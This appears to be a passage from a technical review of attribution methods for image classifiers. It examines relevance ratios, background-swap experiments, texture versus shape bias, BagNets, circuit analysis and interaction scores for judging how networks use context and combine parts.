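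Negative relevance causes a different problem. Bach and colleagues describe the ratio as a measure of positive relevance, but their formula adds up all the scores. Suppose a box of 20 pixels has a total relevance of 10, and the 80 pixels around it have positive scores that total 8 and negative scores that total −8. The formula gives a ratio of 0, as if the context played no part. Counting only positive scores gives 0.2, with 44% of the positive relevance outside the box. But leaving out negative scores discards information, since Nyiri and Gibaru found that pixels with negative contributions also matter to the network's decision.

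Relevance can also leak over the object's border, because units near the border have receptive fields on both sides of it. Suppose that all the evidence is spread evenly over a box 100 pixels wide in the middle of a 224-pixel image, and that the map blurs it with a Gaussian. With a standard deviation of 10 pixels, about 15% of the relevance lands outside the box, and the ratio is 0.05. With 32 pixels, roughly the width measured for VGG-16's last feature map, about 45% lands outside and the ratio is 0.20, even though the network uses no context. The propagation rule also affects how much relevance leaks. Nyiri and Gibaru report that their rule left less relevance scattered around the edges of objects than earlier LRP rules did. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule, layer and kind of box produced it.

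### Boats, horses and Fisher vectors

Bach and colleagues used the ratio to compare a convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier, a leading method before deep networks. The Fisher vector method computes descriptions of thousands of small patches, compares each with typical patches from the training images, and averages the results over the whole image. A linear classifier then scores the average. The network was CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier that they trained further on PASCAL VOC photographs. They tested both on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC 2007 and measured average precision, which is high when images containing the class rank above the others.

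| Class | Precision, network | Precision, Fisher | Ratio, network | Ratio, Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 88.1% | 79.1% | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Boat | 77.2% | 70.9% | 0.28 | 1.08 |
| Horse | 81.6% | 80.5% | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Person | 92.4% | 85.1% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Sofa | 49.5% | 49.3% | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Chair | 51.0% | 51.9% | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Mean of all 20 | 72.1% | 60.0% | 0.30 | 0.43 |

For boats, the Fisher classifier's relevance lay mostly on the water below the boat, while the network's lay on the boat itself. Maps averaged over many boat photographs showed the same difference, with the Fisher relevance at the bottom and the network's in the middle. Bach and colleagues expected the Fisher classifier to do much worse on photographs of boats out of the water, but they did not test this. The similar precision of the two classifiers would not reveal such a weakness.

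The horse photographs contained a more surprising shortcut. In one of them, the Fisher classifier's relevance fell almost entirely on the bottom left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. The average map for horses was also bright in that corner. When Bach and colleagues removed the tag, the Fisher map changed completely, while the network's map hardly changed. This supports their explanation that the Fisher classifier relied on the tag, but they don't report how far the horse score fell.

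A bright tag alone is weaker evidence. *Feature salience* (2026) compared models trained on images with a watermark that predicted the class, images with a watermark that did not, and images without watermarks. All the attribution methods it tested gave the watermark high scores in all three cases. There is more evidence in the horse case, because the tag did predict the class in this dataset and was dark in the network's map of the same photograph.

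The Fisher classifier's ratio for horses is 0.40, slightly below its average for all classes, so the ratio alone does not reveal the classifier's reliance on the tag. A small tag can dominate the maps for some photographs without raising the average ratio much. The individual and averaged maps were therefore more useful here than the ratio.

Bach and colleagues' own figures do not support their general conclusion that deep networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its context. The network has the higher ratio in eight of the 20 classes, including chairs, sofas and people. If a chair's box covered 20% of the image, a ratio of 0.68 would put 73% of the relevance outside it. A year later, the same five researchers, writing as Samek and colleagues, more cautiously reported that context seemed unimportant to the network for aeroplanes and sheep but much more important for chairs and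 sofas.

The comparison between the two classifiers is also uneven. For Fisher vectors, the last step divides each patch's relevance equally among its pixels, which blurs the maps and spreads more relevance across the border. This can explain a small difference in the ratio, but hardly the gap between 0.28 and 1.08 for boats.

### Replacing the background

Researchers can measure how much a prediction depends on context without an attribution map by replacing the image's background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut the objects out of ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which can lower accuracy, so Xiao and colleagues compared backgrounds from a random class with backgrounds from other photographs of the same class. The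 table shows the results for two ResNet-50 models trained differently.

| Training | Original photograph | Background from same class | Background from random class | Gap between backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| The nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |

Both networks lose about 20 percentage points between the original photographs and the random backgrounds, but the same-class control shows that they don't depend equally on context. In the network trained on all of ImageNet, most of the loss already occurs with a background from the same class, while the other network relies more on the kind of background. The other network also identified the class from the background alone in 43.6% of images, compared with 17.8% for the ImageNet network and 11.1% for guessing. The reason for the difference is unclear. Training with finer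 classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and more training images had no noticeable effect.

Xiao and colleagues also report that a network trained on the original photographs needed the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. This figure counts every image that the network classified correctly before the background swap and wrongly after it, so it includes failures caused by pasting and failures in which the new background misled the network. For 87.5% of objects, they found at least one background that made a network answer with the background's class, but this worst-case figure does not estimate how much networks ordinarily rely on backgrounds.

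The more accurate ImageNet networks in the study were better at classifying backgrounds alone but generally lost less accuracy when the background changed. A network can therefore extract information from the context without depending on it. The map comparisons by Lapuschkin and colleagues are broadly consistent with this, since GoogLeNet, the most accurate of three ImageNet networks, had the least relevance outside the object's bounding box.

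More recent experiments show that the dependence persists and varies greatly between classes. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) tested 40 ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers. Li pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and used half of the classifiers to find the hardest way to pair each object with a different background. On new photographs, the other half averaged 43.7% accuracy with this pairing and 50.3% with random pairings.

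As a control, Li pasted each object back onto its own surroundings. The 43.7% figure covers only the 14 classifiers for which this changed the number of correct answers by at most eight in 800. Most of the drop came from a few combinations, especially aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Without those two objects and two backgrounds, the drop was about 3 points. The drop was largest in the classifiers with the lowest ImageNet accuracy, which fits the trend Xiao and colleagues found.

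The aeroplane results are especially useful beside the ratio of 0.09 from PASCAL VOC. Compared with plain grey, backgrounds changed accuracy on aeroplanes by the following amounts, averaged over the 20 classifiers that Li used to choose the pairing:

| Background | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Clouds | −4.2 |
| Sky | −5.5 |
| Sea | −36.5 |
| Grass | −44.1 |
| Building | −51.3 |

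In the older study, an aeroplane has almost no relevance outside its box, yet in the newer one the wrong background at least halves the chance of recognising it. The networks and photographs differ, and slanted aeroplanes make the ratio of outside to inside relevance too low, but the two results need not conflict. The classifiers did slightly better with a grey background than with sky, so they did not depend on the sky. The building lowered their accuracy, but it was not in the original image, so it could not have received relevance there.

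The unit $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ behaves the same way if $x_1$ is evidence from the aeroplane and $x_2$ is interference from the background. In a clear sky, $x_2$ is 0 and gets no relevance, but raising $x_2$ to equal $x_1$ reduces the output to zero.

Rarity does not fully explain the effect of buildings, because 37% of the aeroplane photographs in COCO, the source of Li's images, also contain a building, though a building that fills the background is probably much less common. For dogs, no background changed accuracy by more than about 2 points, so a single figure for "reliance on context" leaves out most of what Li found.

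Training data can change how much a network relies on context even when its architecture stays the same. In Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water, most waterbirds in the training set appear on water and most landbirds on land. The exceptions make up 240 of the 4,795 training images. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained ResNet-50 on this set and measured accuracy for each combination of bird and background. Overall accuracy was 93.6%, but accuracy in the worst combination was 74.9%. When they trained it without the 240 exceptions, accuracy in the worst combination fell to 33.4%.

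Roder and Schweighofer then trained the network on images in which a program had cut out the birds and pasted them onto other backgrounds. This raised accuracy in the worst combination to about 92%, even without the 240 exceptions. Deep networks therefore don't always ignore context. Whether a convolutional network uses the background depends largely on how much that helps it classify its training images.

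### Context for one region of the output

Some networks make several predictions per image. A segmentation network labels every pixel, and an object detector draws boxes and names what is in each. One can therefore examine which context supports the prediction for a particular region or box. For example, if a network labels the upper half of a cyclist "person" and the lower half "rider", the two labels may depend on different surroundings.

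Grid saliency answers this question by removing context and restoring as little as possible. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, start with an image that shows only the object, on a constant colour. A coarse mask $M$, with values between 0 and 1, determines how much of the original surroundings to put back in each place. Let $x_M$ be the resulting image, $T$ the region of the object, $|T|$ its number of pixels and $f_c(x)_p$ the network's score for class $c$ at pixel $p$. The method searches for the mask that minimises

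$$\lambda \sum_i M_i \;+\; \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{p \in T} \max\big(0,\; f_c(x)_p - f_c(x_M)_p\big).$$

The first term penalises restoring a large area, and the second penalises scores in the object's region that remain below their original level. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If the object alone restores the scores, the best mask is empty. Unlike a relevance ratio, this method estimates a removal effect, and relevance that leaks over the border cannot distort the estimate.

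Hoyer and colleagues tested grid saliency on artificial images of handwritten digits, with one texture in the upper half of the background and another in the lower half. In the training images, one digit always came with a particular texture. The networks did worse on images without this pairing, which confirmed that they had learned the shortcut. Grid saliency put more than 90% of its context score in the half with that texture. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients put about half there, which is no better than chance.

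This comparison favours grid saliency more than it should. The version of integrated gradients that Hoyer and colleagues used does not multiply by the input, so it measures average sensitivity instead of contribution. They also did not test LRP. The test therefore shows that sensitivity is a poor guide to learned context, but not that every backward-pass method would fail.

In street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, bicycles received 22% of the context score for cyclists that the network correctly labelled "rider". For cyclists that it labelled "person", bicycles received only 10%, and buildings received the most, 24%. Bicycles also received 18% for pedestrians mislabelled "rider", compared with 3% for pedestrians labelled correctly. In another photograph, a network labelled a cow on a road as a horse, and removing everything but the cow corrected the label. This is direct evidence that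 the context caused the error, though only for one image.

A small mask does not show all the context that a network uses. If either a bicycle or a helmet would be enough to restore the label "rider", the smallest mask includes only one of them. Grid saliency finds context that is sufficient alongside the object, but a different part of the surroundings might also have been sufficient.

*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) applies relevance propagation to segmentation and detection models. For segmentation, the method starts with a relevance of 1 at every output pixel that has the chosen label and 0 elsewhere. For detection, it starts from the class score of one box. The resulting maps often look much like the predicted region and reveal little, so the method separates them by channel,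 as Concept Relevance Propagation does for classifiers.

Each channel then gets a context score, the share of its positive relevance that lies outside the object, averaged over many images. The score depends on the class as well as the channel. For example, one channel in the detector YOLOv6 responded to wavy textures in blankets when detecting beds, in feathers when detecting birds, and in the surrounding water when detecting boats.

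Dreyer and colleagues checked the context scores by replacing the backgrounds with noise or plain colours and measuring how much each channel's relevance changed. The scores had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.80 with these changes in four networks. A context score is therefore a moderately good indicator of which channels react to the background. But the check measured changes in relevance, so it does not show how much the network's answer would change.

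To test the effect of context, researchers altered individual images and channels. Channels for dogs contributed to detecting frisbees, and in one photograph the detector missed the frisbee after they painted out the dog. When they switched off the dog channels instead, the frisbee logit fell by only about 6% on average in images with a dog, and hardly at all in images without one. The two results are compatible because a detector reports only objects that score above a threshold, so a small fall can make it miss an object whose score was already close to that threshold.

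Such dependence may come from how often objects appear together in the training data. A person appears in 97% of the images with a surfboard, but only 5% of the images with a person contain a surfboard. Consistent with this, switching off person channels affected surfboard detection more than switching off surfboard channels affected person detection.

### What a relevance share predicts

Suppose a "boat" logit is 8, and the map assigns 6 to the boat and 2 to the water. Under the chosen rule, the water supplied a quarter of the logit for this image. The logit would not necessarily fall to 6 if the boat were on dry land. It would if the network added separate contributions from the boat and the background, and the new background contributed nothing.

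In real networks, removing a signal can lower the output by more or less than the signal's contribution. If a unit outputs the larger of two signals, removing the larger one can lower the output by much less than its contribution. If a unit multiplies two signals, removing either one can lower the output by more than its contribution. A relevance share therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the effect of changing the context.

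Even a correct forecast of one logit is not enough to determine which class the network will predict. If "boat" falls from 8 to 6 and "car" stays at 4, the network still predicts "boat". If the new background is a road that raises "car" to 7, the prediction changes to "car". The water's relevance share is 25% in both cases.

A compact map is weak evidence that a network doesn't need the rest of the image. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, but keeping only the highlighted region reduced the network's confidence by 97.4% on average. The paper attributes this drop to lost contextual evidence, though the masking itself may have caused some of it.

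Interventions have to separate the effect of context from the effect of editing the image. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. It erases an object, such as a frisbee, leaves the objects that usually appear with it, and asks the model whether the erased object is there. As a control, it asks about an unrelated object that is also absent from the edited image. If the model wrongly answers "yes" with a probability of 0.30 for the frisbee and 0.05 for the unrelated object, its measured reliance on context is 0.25. This method tests whether context alone can lead a model to report an object, while a background swap shows whether the network still recognises an object without its usual context.

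Relevance is still useful for deciding which intervention to try, as the dog and the frisbee show. It is less informative when the network has been trained to reduce it. The ISNet, which *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* builds on, is trained with object outlines and a penalty on LRP relevance in the background. The paper argues that this also restricts the background's influence on the output. A low share of relevance outside the object is then a result of the training objective, and only changing the background can test whether the network also relies on it less.

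## Whether a network adds up local evidence or combines it

A relevance share doesn't show how a network combines the boat with the water, and the same uncertainty applies to the parts of a single object. A network could recognise a car by adding a little evidence for each wheel and window, wherever they are, or it could respond only when windows sit above wheels. In both cases, relevance would fall on the wheels and the windows.

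### Two functions with the same map

Let $a$ be 1 if a wheel is present and 0 if it is absent, and let $b$ be the same for a window. An averaging unit computes $(a+b)/2$. A threshold unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, which is 0 unless both parts are present. When both are present, each unit outputs 1.

Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assigns the wheel and the window 1/2 each in both units. The averaging unit has a gradient of 1/2 along the whole path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The threshold unit has a gradient of 0 on the first half of the path and 1 on the second half, which also averages to 1/2. But removing the wheel lowers the averaging unit's output to 1/2 and the threshold unit's output to 0.

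The basic LRP rule's scores depend on whether its denominator includes the threshold unit's bias of −1. If it does, the wheel and the window receive 1 each and the bias receives −1. If it doesn't, the wheel and the window receive 1/2 each, as in the averaging unit. But scores of 1 still don't prove that the unit needs both parts, because the linear function $a+b-1$, which only adds its inputs, gets the same scores.

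| With both parts present | $(a+b)/2$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | $a+b-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, each part | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Basic rule, bias included, each part | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Basic rule, bias left out, each part | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fall if one part is removed | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fall if both are removed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Interaction | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is the sum of the two separate falls minus the joint fall, which equals

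$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0).$$

The interaction is zero whenever the effects of the two parts add up. Computing it requires the network's output for an input with only a wheel and for one with only a window, and the straight path of integrated gradients never passes through either. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the paper that introduced integrated gradients, acknowledges in its conclusion that it does not address interactions between inputs or the network's logic.

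Interaction and sensitivity to arrangement are also different properties. Tiny VGG's final layer has a separate weight for each location, so moving a wheel can change the logit even though the layer only adds. If a network instead passes the strongest wheel response and the strongest window response from anywhere in the image to the threshold unit, the unit activates only when both parts are present, regardless of where they are. Showing that a network detects windows above wheels wherever the car stands requires evidence of both interaction and sensitivity to arrangement.

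### The outline of a sheep

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier. For sheep, the network had an average precision of 74.0%, compared with 49.6% for the Fisher classifier. The Fisher classifier's relevance fell on the wool and the grass, while much of the network's fell on the border of the sheep. They concluded from the relevance maps that the network modelled the exact shape of the sheep, and that this explained most of its advantage.

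A network that only adds up edges could produce the same map. Suppose the outline consists of 20 short edges, each with a detector that outputs 1. If the network multiplies each output by 0.4 and adds up the results, the sheep logit is 8. If it instead adds up the 20 outputs, subtracts 12 and applies a ReLU, the logit is also 8. Integrated gradients gives every edge a score of 0.4 in both cases, so both maps trace the outline. But if a bush hides eight of the edges, the first logit falls to 4.8 and the second to 0.

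The LRP rules in the sheep study leave biases out, so a threshold like the −12 would not appear in the map. The lack of relevance on the wool is also weak evidence that the network uses shape, because the network received the photographs at a lower resolution than the Fisher classifier did, which made the wool harder to detect. A better test would keep the pieces of the outline but rearrange them.

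### Texture, shape and shuffled pieces

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether people and networks classify images by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface appearance of another, to make 1,280 pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's, 17.2% of VGG-16's and 31.2% of GoogLeNet's.

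This preference came largely from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which each photograph is given the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicts the class. A ResNet-50 trained on it chose the shape 81% of the time. The architecture can therefore learn to rely on shape, even though ordinary ImageNet training does not require it to.

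Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the conflict pictures favour texture. Style transfer spreads the texture over both the object and the background, and it copies small pieces of shape, such as contours, from the texture image. Participants in the 2018 experiment answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have made them favour shape.

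Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs. They cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disturb shape. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each network kept, as a share.

| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
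| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. But the comparison is uneven, because by their own measures the smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle leaves only 18% of the shape. Shuffling may therefore cause the greater loss partly because it is a stronger intervention.

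The result of the 6×6 shuffle doesn't show that the network combines distant parts either, because a network that only added up evidence from squares 33 pixels wide would also do much worse with the smaller pieces. The 6×6 pieces are about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling them would leave about 3% of those squares uncut, compared with about 44% for the 3×3 shuffle.

The modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet50 kept under the 6×6 shuffle, with the same architecture. Burgert and colleagues credit stronger regularisation, more varied training images and longer training. They also warn that some training methods, such as blanking out parts of images, may resemble the shuffle. The network may therefore have become better at handling broken images without using more of the arrangement.

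Shuffling shows what a network can do without the original arrangement. People kept 97% of their accuracy under the 3×3 shuffle, although they can see how the parts of an object fit together. A network that scores high after shuffling may therefore still use arrangement when it is available.

### BagNets: networks that can only add

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network could classify images by only adding up local evidence. Their BagNets are ResNet-50s in which 1×1 convolutions replace most of the 3×3 ones, limiting the receptive field of the last feature map to 9, 17 or 33 pixels. BagNet-33 keeps five 3×3 convolutions, which widen the field by 2, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels because of the strides between them.

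The network computes 2,048 features for each square patch. A linear classifier turns them into evidence for each class, and the logit is the average of that evidence over all patches. Class activation mapping divides a logit among cells in the same way, but here each cell's value depends only on its own small patch, so the map shows exactly how much evidence each patch contributed. Moving a patch's features elsewhere in the last feature map would not change the logit.

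BagNet-33's map gives the exact contribution of each patch to the class score, but not of each pixel. Within each 33×33-pixel patch, BagNet-33 is still a deep nonlinear network and can respond to how the pixels of an eye or a beak are arranged. Finding which pixels in the patch mattered would still require an attribution method.

BagNet-33 had the correct class among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet images. BagNet-17 did so for 80.5%, about as many as AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 contest. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%. The patches with the most evidence often showed why local features are enough. BagNets recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the photographs hold the fish up. They recognised book jackets by their text, and so confused them with T-shirts and websites.

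Brendel and Bethge then tested whether standard networks also add up distant evidence. They divided each image into square patches and replaced every second patch in every second row with its average colour, which masks about a quarter of the image. With $\delta_i$ as the change to patch $i$, they compared the joint fall in the logit with the sum of the separate falls:

$$f(x) - f\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i \big(f(x) - f(x + \delta_i)\big).$$

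For a BagNet, the two quantities are equal if the masked patches are further apart than the width of its receptive field. In VGG-16, they were strongly correlated when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. The correlation was weaker in deeper and more accurate networks, which indicates more interaction between distant parts of the image.

A high correlation shows that the sum of the separate falls predicts the joint fall, but not that the two are equal. If the separate falls add up to 2, 4 and 6 for three images and the joint falls are 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect, although each joint fall is only half the sum.

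VGG-16 also looked similar to a BagNet in other tests. Its top-five accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when a texture algorithm scrambled the images, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. The algorithm preserves statistics of a network's hidden activations, so it may keep the information that VGG-16 relies on. The same approach does not work for ResNets, for reasons that Brendel and Bethge say are not fully understood.

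BagNet maps also located patches that mattered to other networks. When the 100 highest-ranked 8×8 patches were masked, ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class was 0.263 with BagNet-17's ranking, compared with 0.492 with integrated gradients and 0.545 with the epsilon rule, both computed on ResNet-50 itself. The two networks therefore use many of the same local features. But this test cannot show whether ResNet-50 adds up those features or combines them, because a network that requires a wheel and a window together would also lose confidence if the wheel were masked.

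Similar accuracy is even weaker evidence of a similar strategy. BagNets classify most ImageNet photographs correctly by adding up evidence from small patches, but that doesn't mean ResNet-50 does the same. Brendel and Bethge claim only that many networks follow such a strategy at least in part. Networks with different strategies could also make similar errors, because some classes may be harder than others for any strategy.

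Stylized-ImageNet reveals a difference that ordinary accuracy hides. Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested both kinds of network on each dataset, with these top-five accuracies:

| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 10.0% |

The gap between ResNet-50 and BagNet-33 grows from 6.5 to 30.1 percentage points. Unlike BagNet-33, ResNet-50 can learn to use information from further apart when small patches carry less information.

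Later work has applied limited receptive fields to other tasks. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) uses them to decide whether two photographs show the same person. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) uses BagNet-33 as the local branch of a model for diagnosing a muscle disease and combines its features with those of a global branch. BagNet's maps still show where the local features in such a model came from, but they no longer divide the final output exactly, because the output is not a plain sum over patches.

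### The same pieces in two arrangements

A more direct test of arrangement changes the correct answer while keeping the local pieces the same. For *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues used an image generator to create sets of 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, and another, such as an elephant, when rearranged. A network gets credit for a pair only if it recognises both objects. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81, or 1.2%.

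The three BagNets solved between 1.4% and 5.5% of the pairs, so the pieces and the seams between them provide few clues. ResNet-50 solved 16.7%, so it seems to make some use of how the pieces are arranged, but far less than the best of the 86 networks. All the scores quoted here are consistent with a total of 72 pairs, which would mean that BagNet-33 solved 4 and ResNet-50 solved 12.

Two similar transformers had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy but solved very different shares of the pairs, so accuracy was a poor guide to their strategy. The one trained on ImageNet labels had an accuracy of 76.4% and solved 23.6% of the pairs. SigLIP, which was trained to match images with text, had an accuracy of 75.0% and solved 77.8%.

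Training methods that raised the preference for shape over texture, including Stylized-ImageNet, barely changed the anagram score. A network can classify by shape more often because it has become worse at using texture. The earlier rise from 22% to 81% is therefore weaker evidence that the network combines parts than it first appears.

A network trained on photographs may also score low on the anagrams because their style, which imitates simple paintings on a grey background, is unfamiliar. Doshi and colleagues also compared the networks' internal activity to find out at which layer, if any, a network shifts from representing the pieces to representing the whole object. In ResNet-50, two pictures made of the same pieces produced more similar activity than two pictures of the same category, even in the last layer. In a high-scoring transformer, the category mattered more by the later layers.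 This supports their view that ResNet-50 relies mostly on the pieces.

### A car detector in the weights

ResNet-50's low anagram score doesn't rule out individual units that respond to arrangement. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one such unit, which responds to cars, in a middle layer of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. The unit has excitatory weights from window detectors at the top of its filter and from wheel detectors at the bottom.

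These weights provide something that an attribution map lacks, because they also determine what the unit would do with other arrangements. Consider a simplified car filter with a weight of 1 for a window at the top, 1 for a wheel at the bottom, and 0 everywhere else:

| Input | Output with bias 0 | Output with bias −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Window above wheel | 2 | 1 |
| Wheel only, at the bottom | 1 | 0 |
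| Wheel above window | 0 | 0 |

The positions of the weights make both versions sensitive to arrangement, but only the version with a bias of −1 needs both parts. Showing that windows at the top and wheels at the bottom each excite the real unit therefore does not establish that it needs both, because that also depends on its bias and on the strength of the incoming signals.

An earlier layer contains curve detectors, which respond to arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each takes input from simpler curve detectors through a 5×5 grid of weights. The positive weights lie along the curve, so short arcs that match the curve at each point excite the unit, while arcs in the opposite orientation inhibit it. Across a 33-pixel patch, a curve of this radius departs from a straight line by only about 2 pixels, so a larger receptive field makes the curve much easier to identify.

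Olah and colleagues checked this account by setting all the weights of such a circuit by hand, and the hand-set circuit behaved much like the original detector. This is stronger evidence than an attribution map that highlights the outline of a curve, because it tests whether the proposed mechanism is enough to produce the response.

The circuit for dog heads is more elaborate. The network first detects left-facing and right-facing heads in separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them into units that respond to both. Units for a head with a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side of the neck. A network that only counted eyes, snouts and fur would not need this structure.

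The weights can also be hard to interpret. Many filters in InceptionV1 follow a 1×1 convolution, and Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together, which ignores a ReLU between them. Some units respond to several unrelated things. For example, in the layer after the car detector, the network spreads its car feature over units that mainly detect dogs.

The weights also don't show how much a class score depends on a unit. InceptionV1 contains these detectors for curves, cars and dog heads, yet more than two thirds of its matching answers in the 2018 experiment were for the texture. A network can detect arrangements and still rely mostly on local texture for its answer.

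### Concept graphs

Relevance can show which internal features contributed to a prediction. Achtibat and colleagues use Concept Relevance Propagation to graph these features across layers. They choose one channel, pass its relevance back to the layer below, and add up what each lower channel receives. Repeating this for the most relevant lower channels gives a graph whose links show shares of relevance.

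One example starts from a VGG-16 channel labelled "animal on branch", in a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird. The channel's relevance came partly from channels for horizontal wood and brown, knobby surfaces, and partly from channels for colourful feathers and threads. An ordinary map would show only bright areas on the bird and the branch. The graph also shows what the network detected there and which lower features contributed to the higher one.

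However, the shares don't show whether the channel responds only when both the animal and the branch are present. Feathers and wood can each receive half of the relevance whether the channel's value is an average or has a threshold that requires both. The shares also don't show whether the bird has to be above the branch. Separate maps for the lower channels show where the wood and feathers are in this photograph, but one would have to move the branch to find out whether its position matters.

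Kim, Han and Kwak propose a different graph, the Interlayer Concept Graph. Here a concept is a direction in channel space, so it can involve many channels. For each layer, they group the channel vectors from many images and locations into clusters and use the cluster centres as concepts. They then describe each location as a combination of a few concepts. If $u_{pq}$ is the amount of an earlier concept $q$ at location $p$, and $S_t$ measures how closely the later layer's activity matches a later concept $t$, the strength of the link is

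$$E(q \to t) = \sum_p A(u_{pq}, S_t),$$

where $A$ is an attribution score. The researchers chose integrated gradients for $A$ after testing several methods on 100 images with ResNet50. They deleted or inserted earlier concepts in order of importance and measured how the match with the later concept changed. With integrated gradients, the match fell fastest during deletion and rose fastest during insertion.

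Inserting only the concepts with positive scores sometimes produced a better match than inserting all the concepts. In those cases, the other concepts were suppressing the later concept, which a map of positive relevance would not show.

The graph can help explain an error. ResNet50 classified one photograph of a tiger cat as "boxer", a dog breed. One route through the graph led from stripes and feline legs in the lower half of the image to "tiger cat", while another led from features in the upper half to "boxer". A single map for "boxer" could show the upper area, but not the sequence of features that connected that area to the wrong class.

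The link formula sums over all locations, so it loses the spatial arrangement of the parts. Swapping windows and wheels in the earlier layer could change a link's value, but the value alone doesn't show which part was above the other. Integrated gradients also splits credit equally between two concepts that are useful only together, as it does for the threshold unit.

Another limitation is that the graph explains only an approximation of the network's activity. In the layers tested, the channel vectors reconstructed from concepts differed from the originals by 37% to 69% of the originals' length. The concepts may leave out some of the information that determines how features combine.

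### Scores for pairs of locations

Other methods measure interactions between inputs directly. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) aims to separate the influence that features have together from the influence they have independently. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, use a simplified version for pairs of pixels. They compare the output for the full image with the outputs after removing either pixel and after removing both:

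$$\frac{\lVert f(x) - f(x_{-A}) - f(x_{-B}) + f(x_{-A,-B}) \rVert}{\lVert f(x) \rVert}.$$

The numerator is the size of the interaction defined above, which is 0 for the averaging unit and 1 for the threshold unit. In transformers that classified handwritten digits and small photographs, interactions weakened as the distance between pixels grew. Pixels on an object's edge interacted more with nearby pixels inside the object than with other nearby pixels. These results may not apply to convolutional networks, where receptive fields restrict which pixels can interact in the early layers.

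Taking the interaction's absolute value also discards its sign. For $\max(a,b)$ with both inputs at 1, removing either input alone leaves the output unchanged and removing both lowers it by 1, so the interaction is −1. The threshold unit's interaction is +1. Singhvi and colleagues' measure gives 1 in both cases, although the maximum needs only one of the inputs and the threshold unit needs both.

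*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) obtains pair scores by applying an attribution method twice. The first application gives the wheel a score, and the second divides that score between the wheel and the window. For the averaging unit, integrated gradients gives the wheel $a/2$, which does not depend on the window. For the threshold unit, it gives

$$a\left(1 - \frac{1}{a+b}\right) \quad\text{when } a+b > 1,$$

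which does depend on the window. Applying integrated gradients again, with both parts present, gives these scores:

| | Wheel alone | Window alone | Wheel and window together | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging unit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Threshold unit | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 1 |

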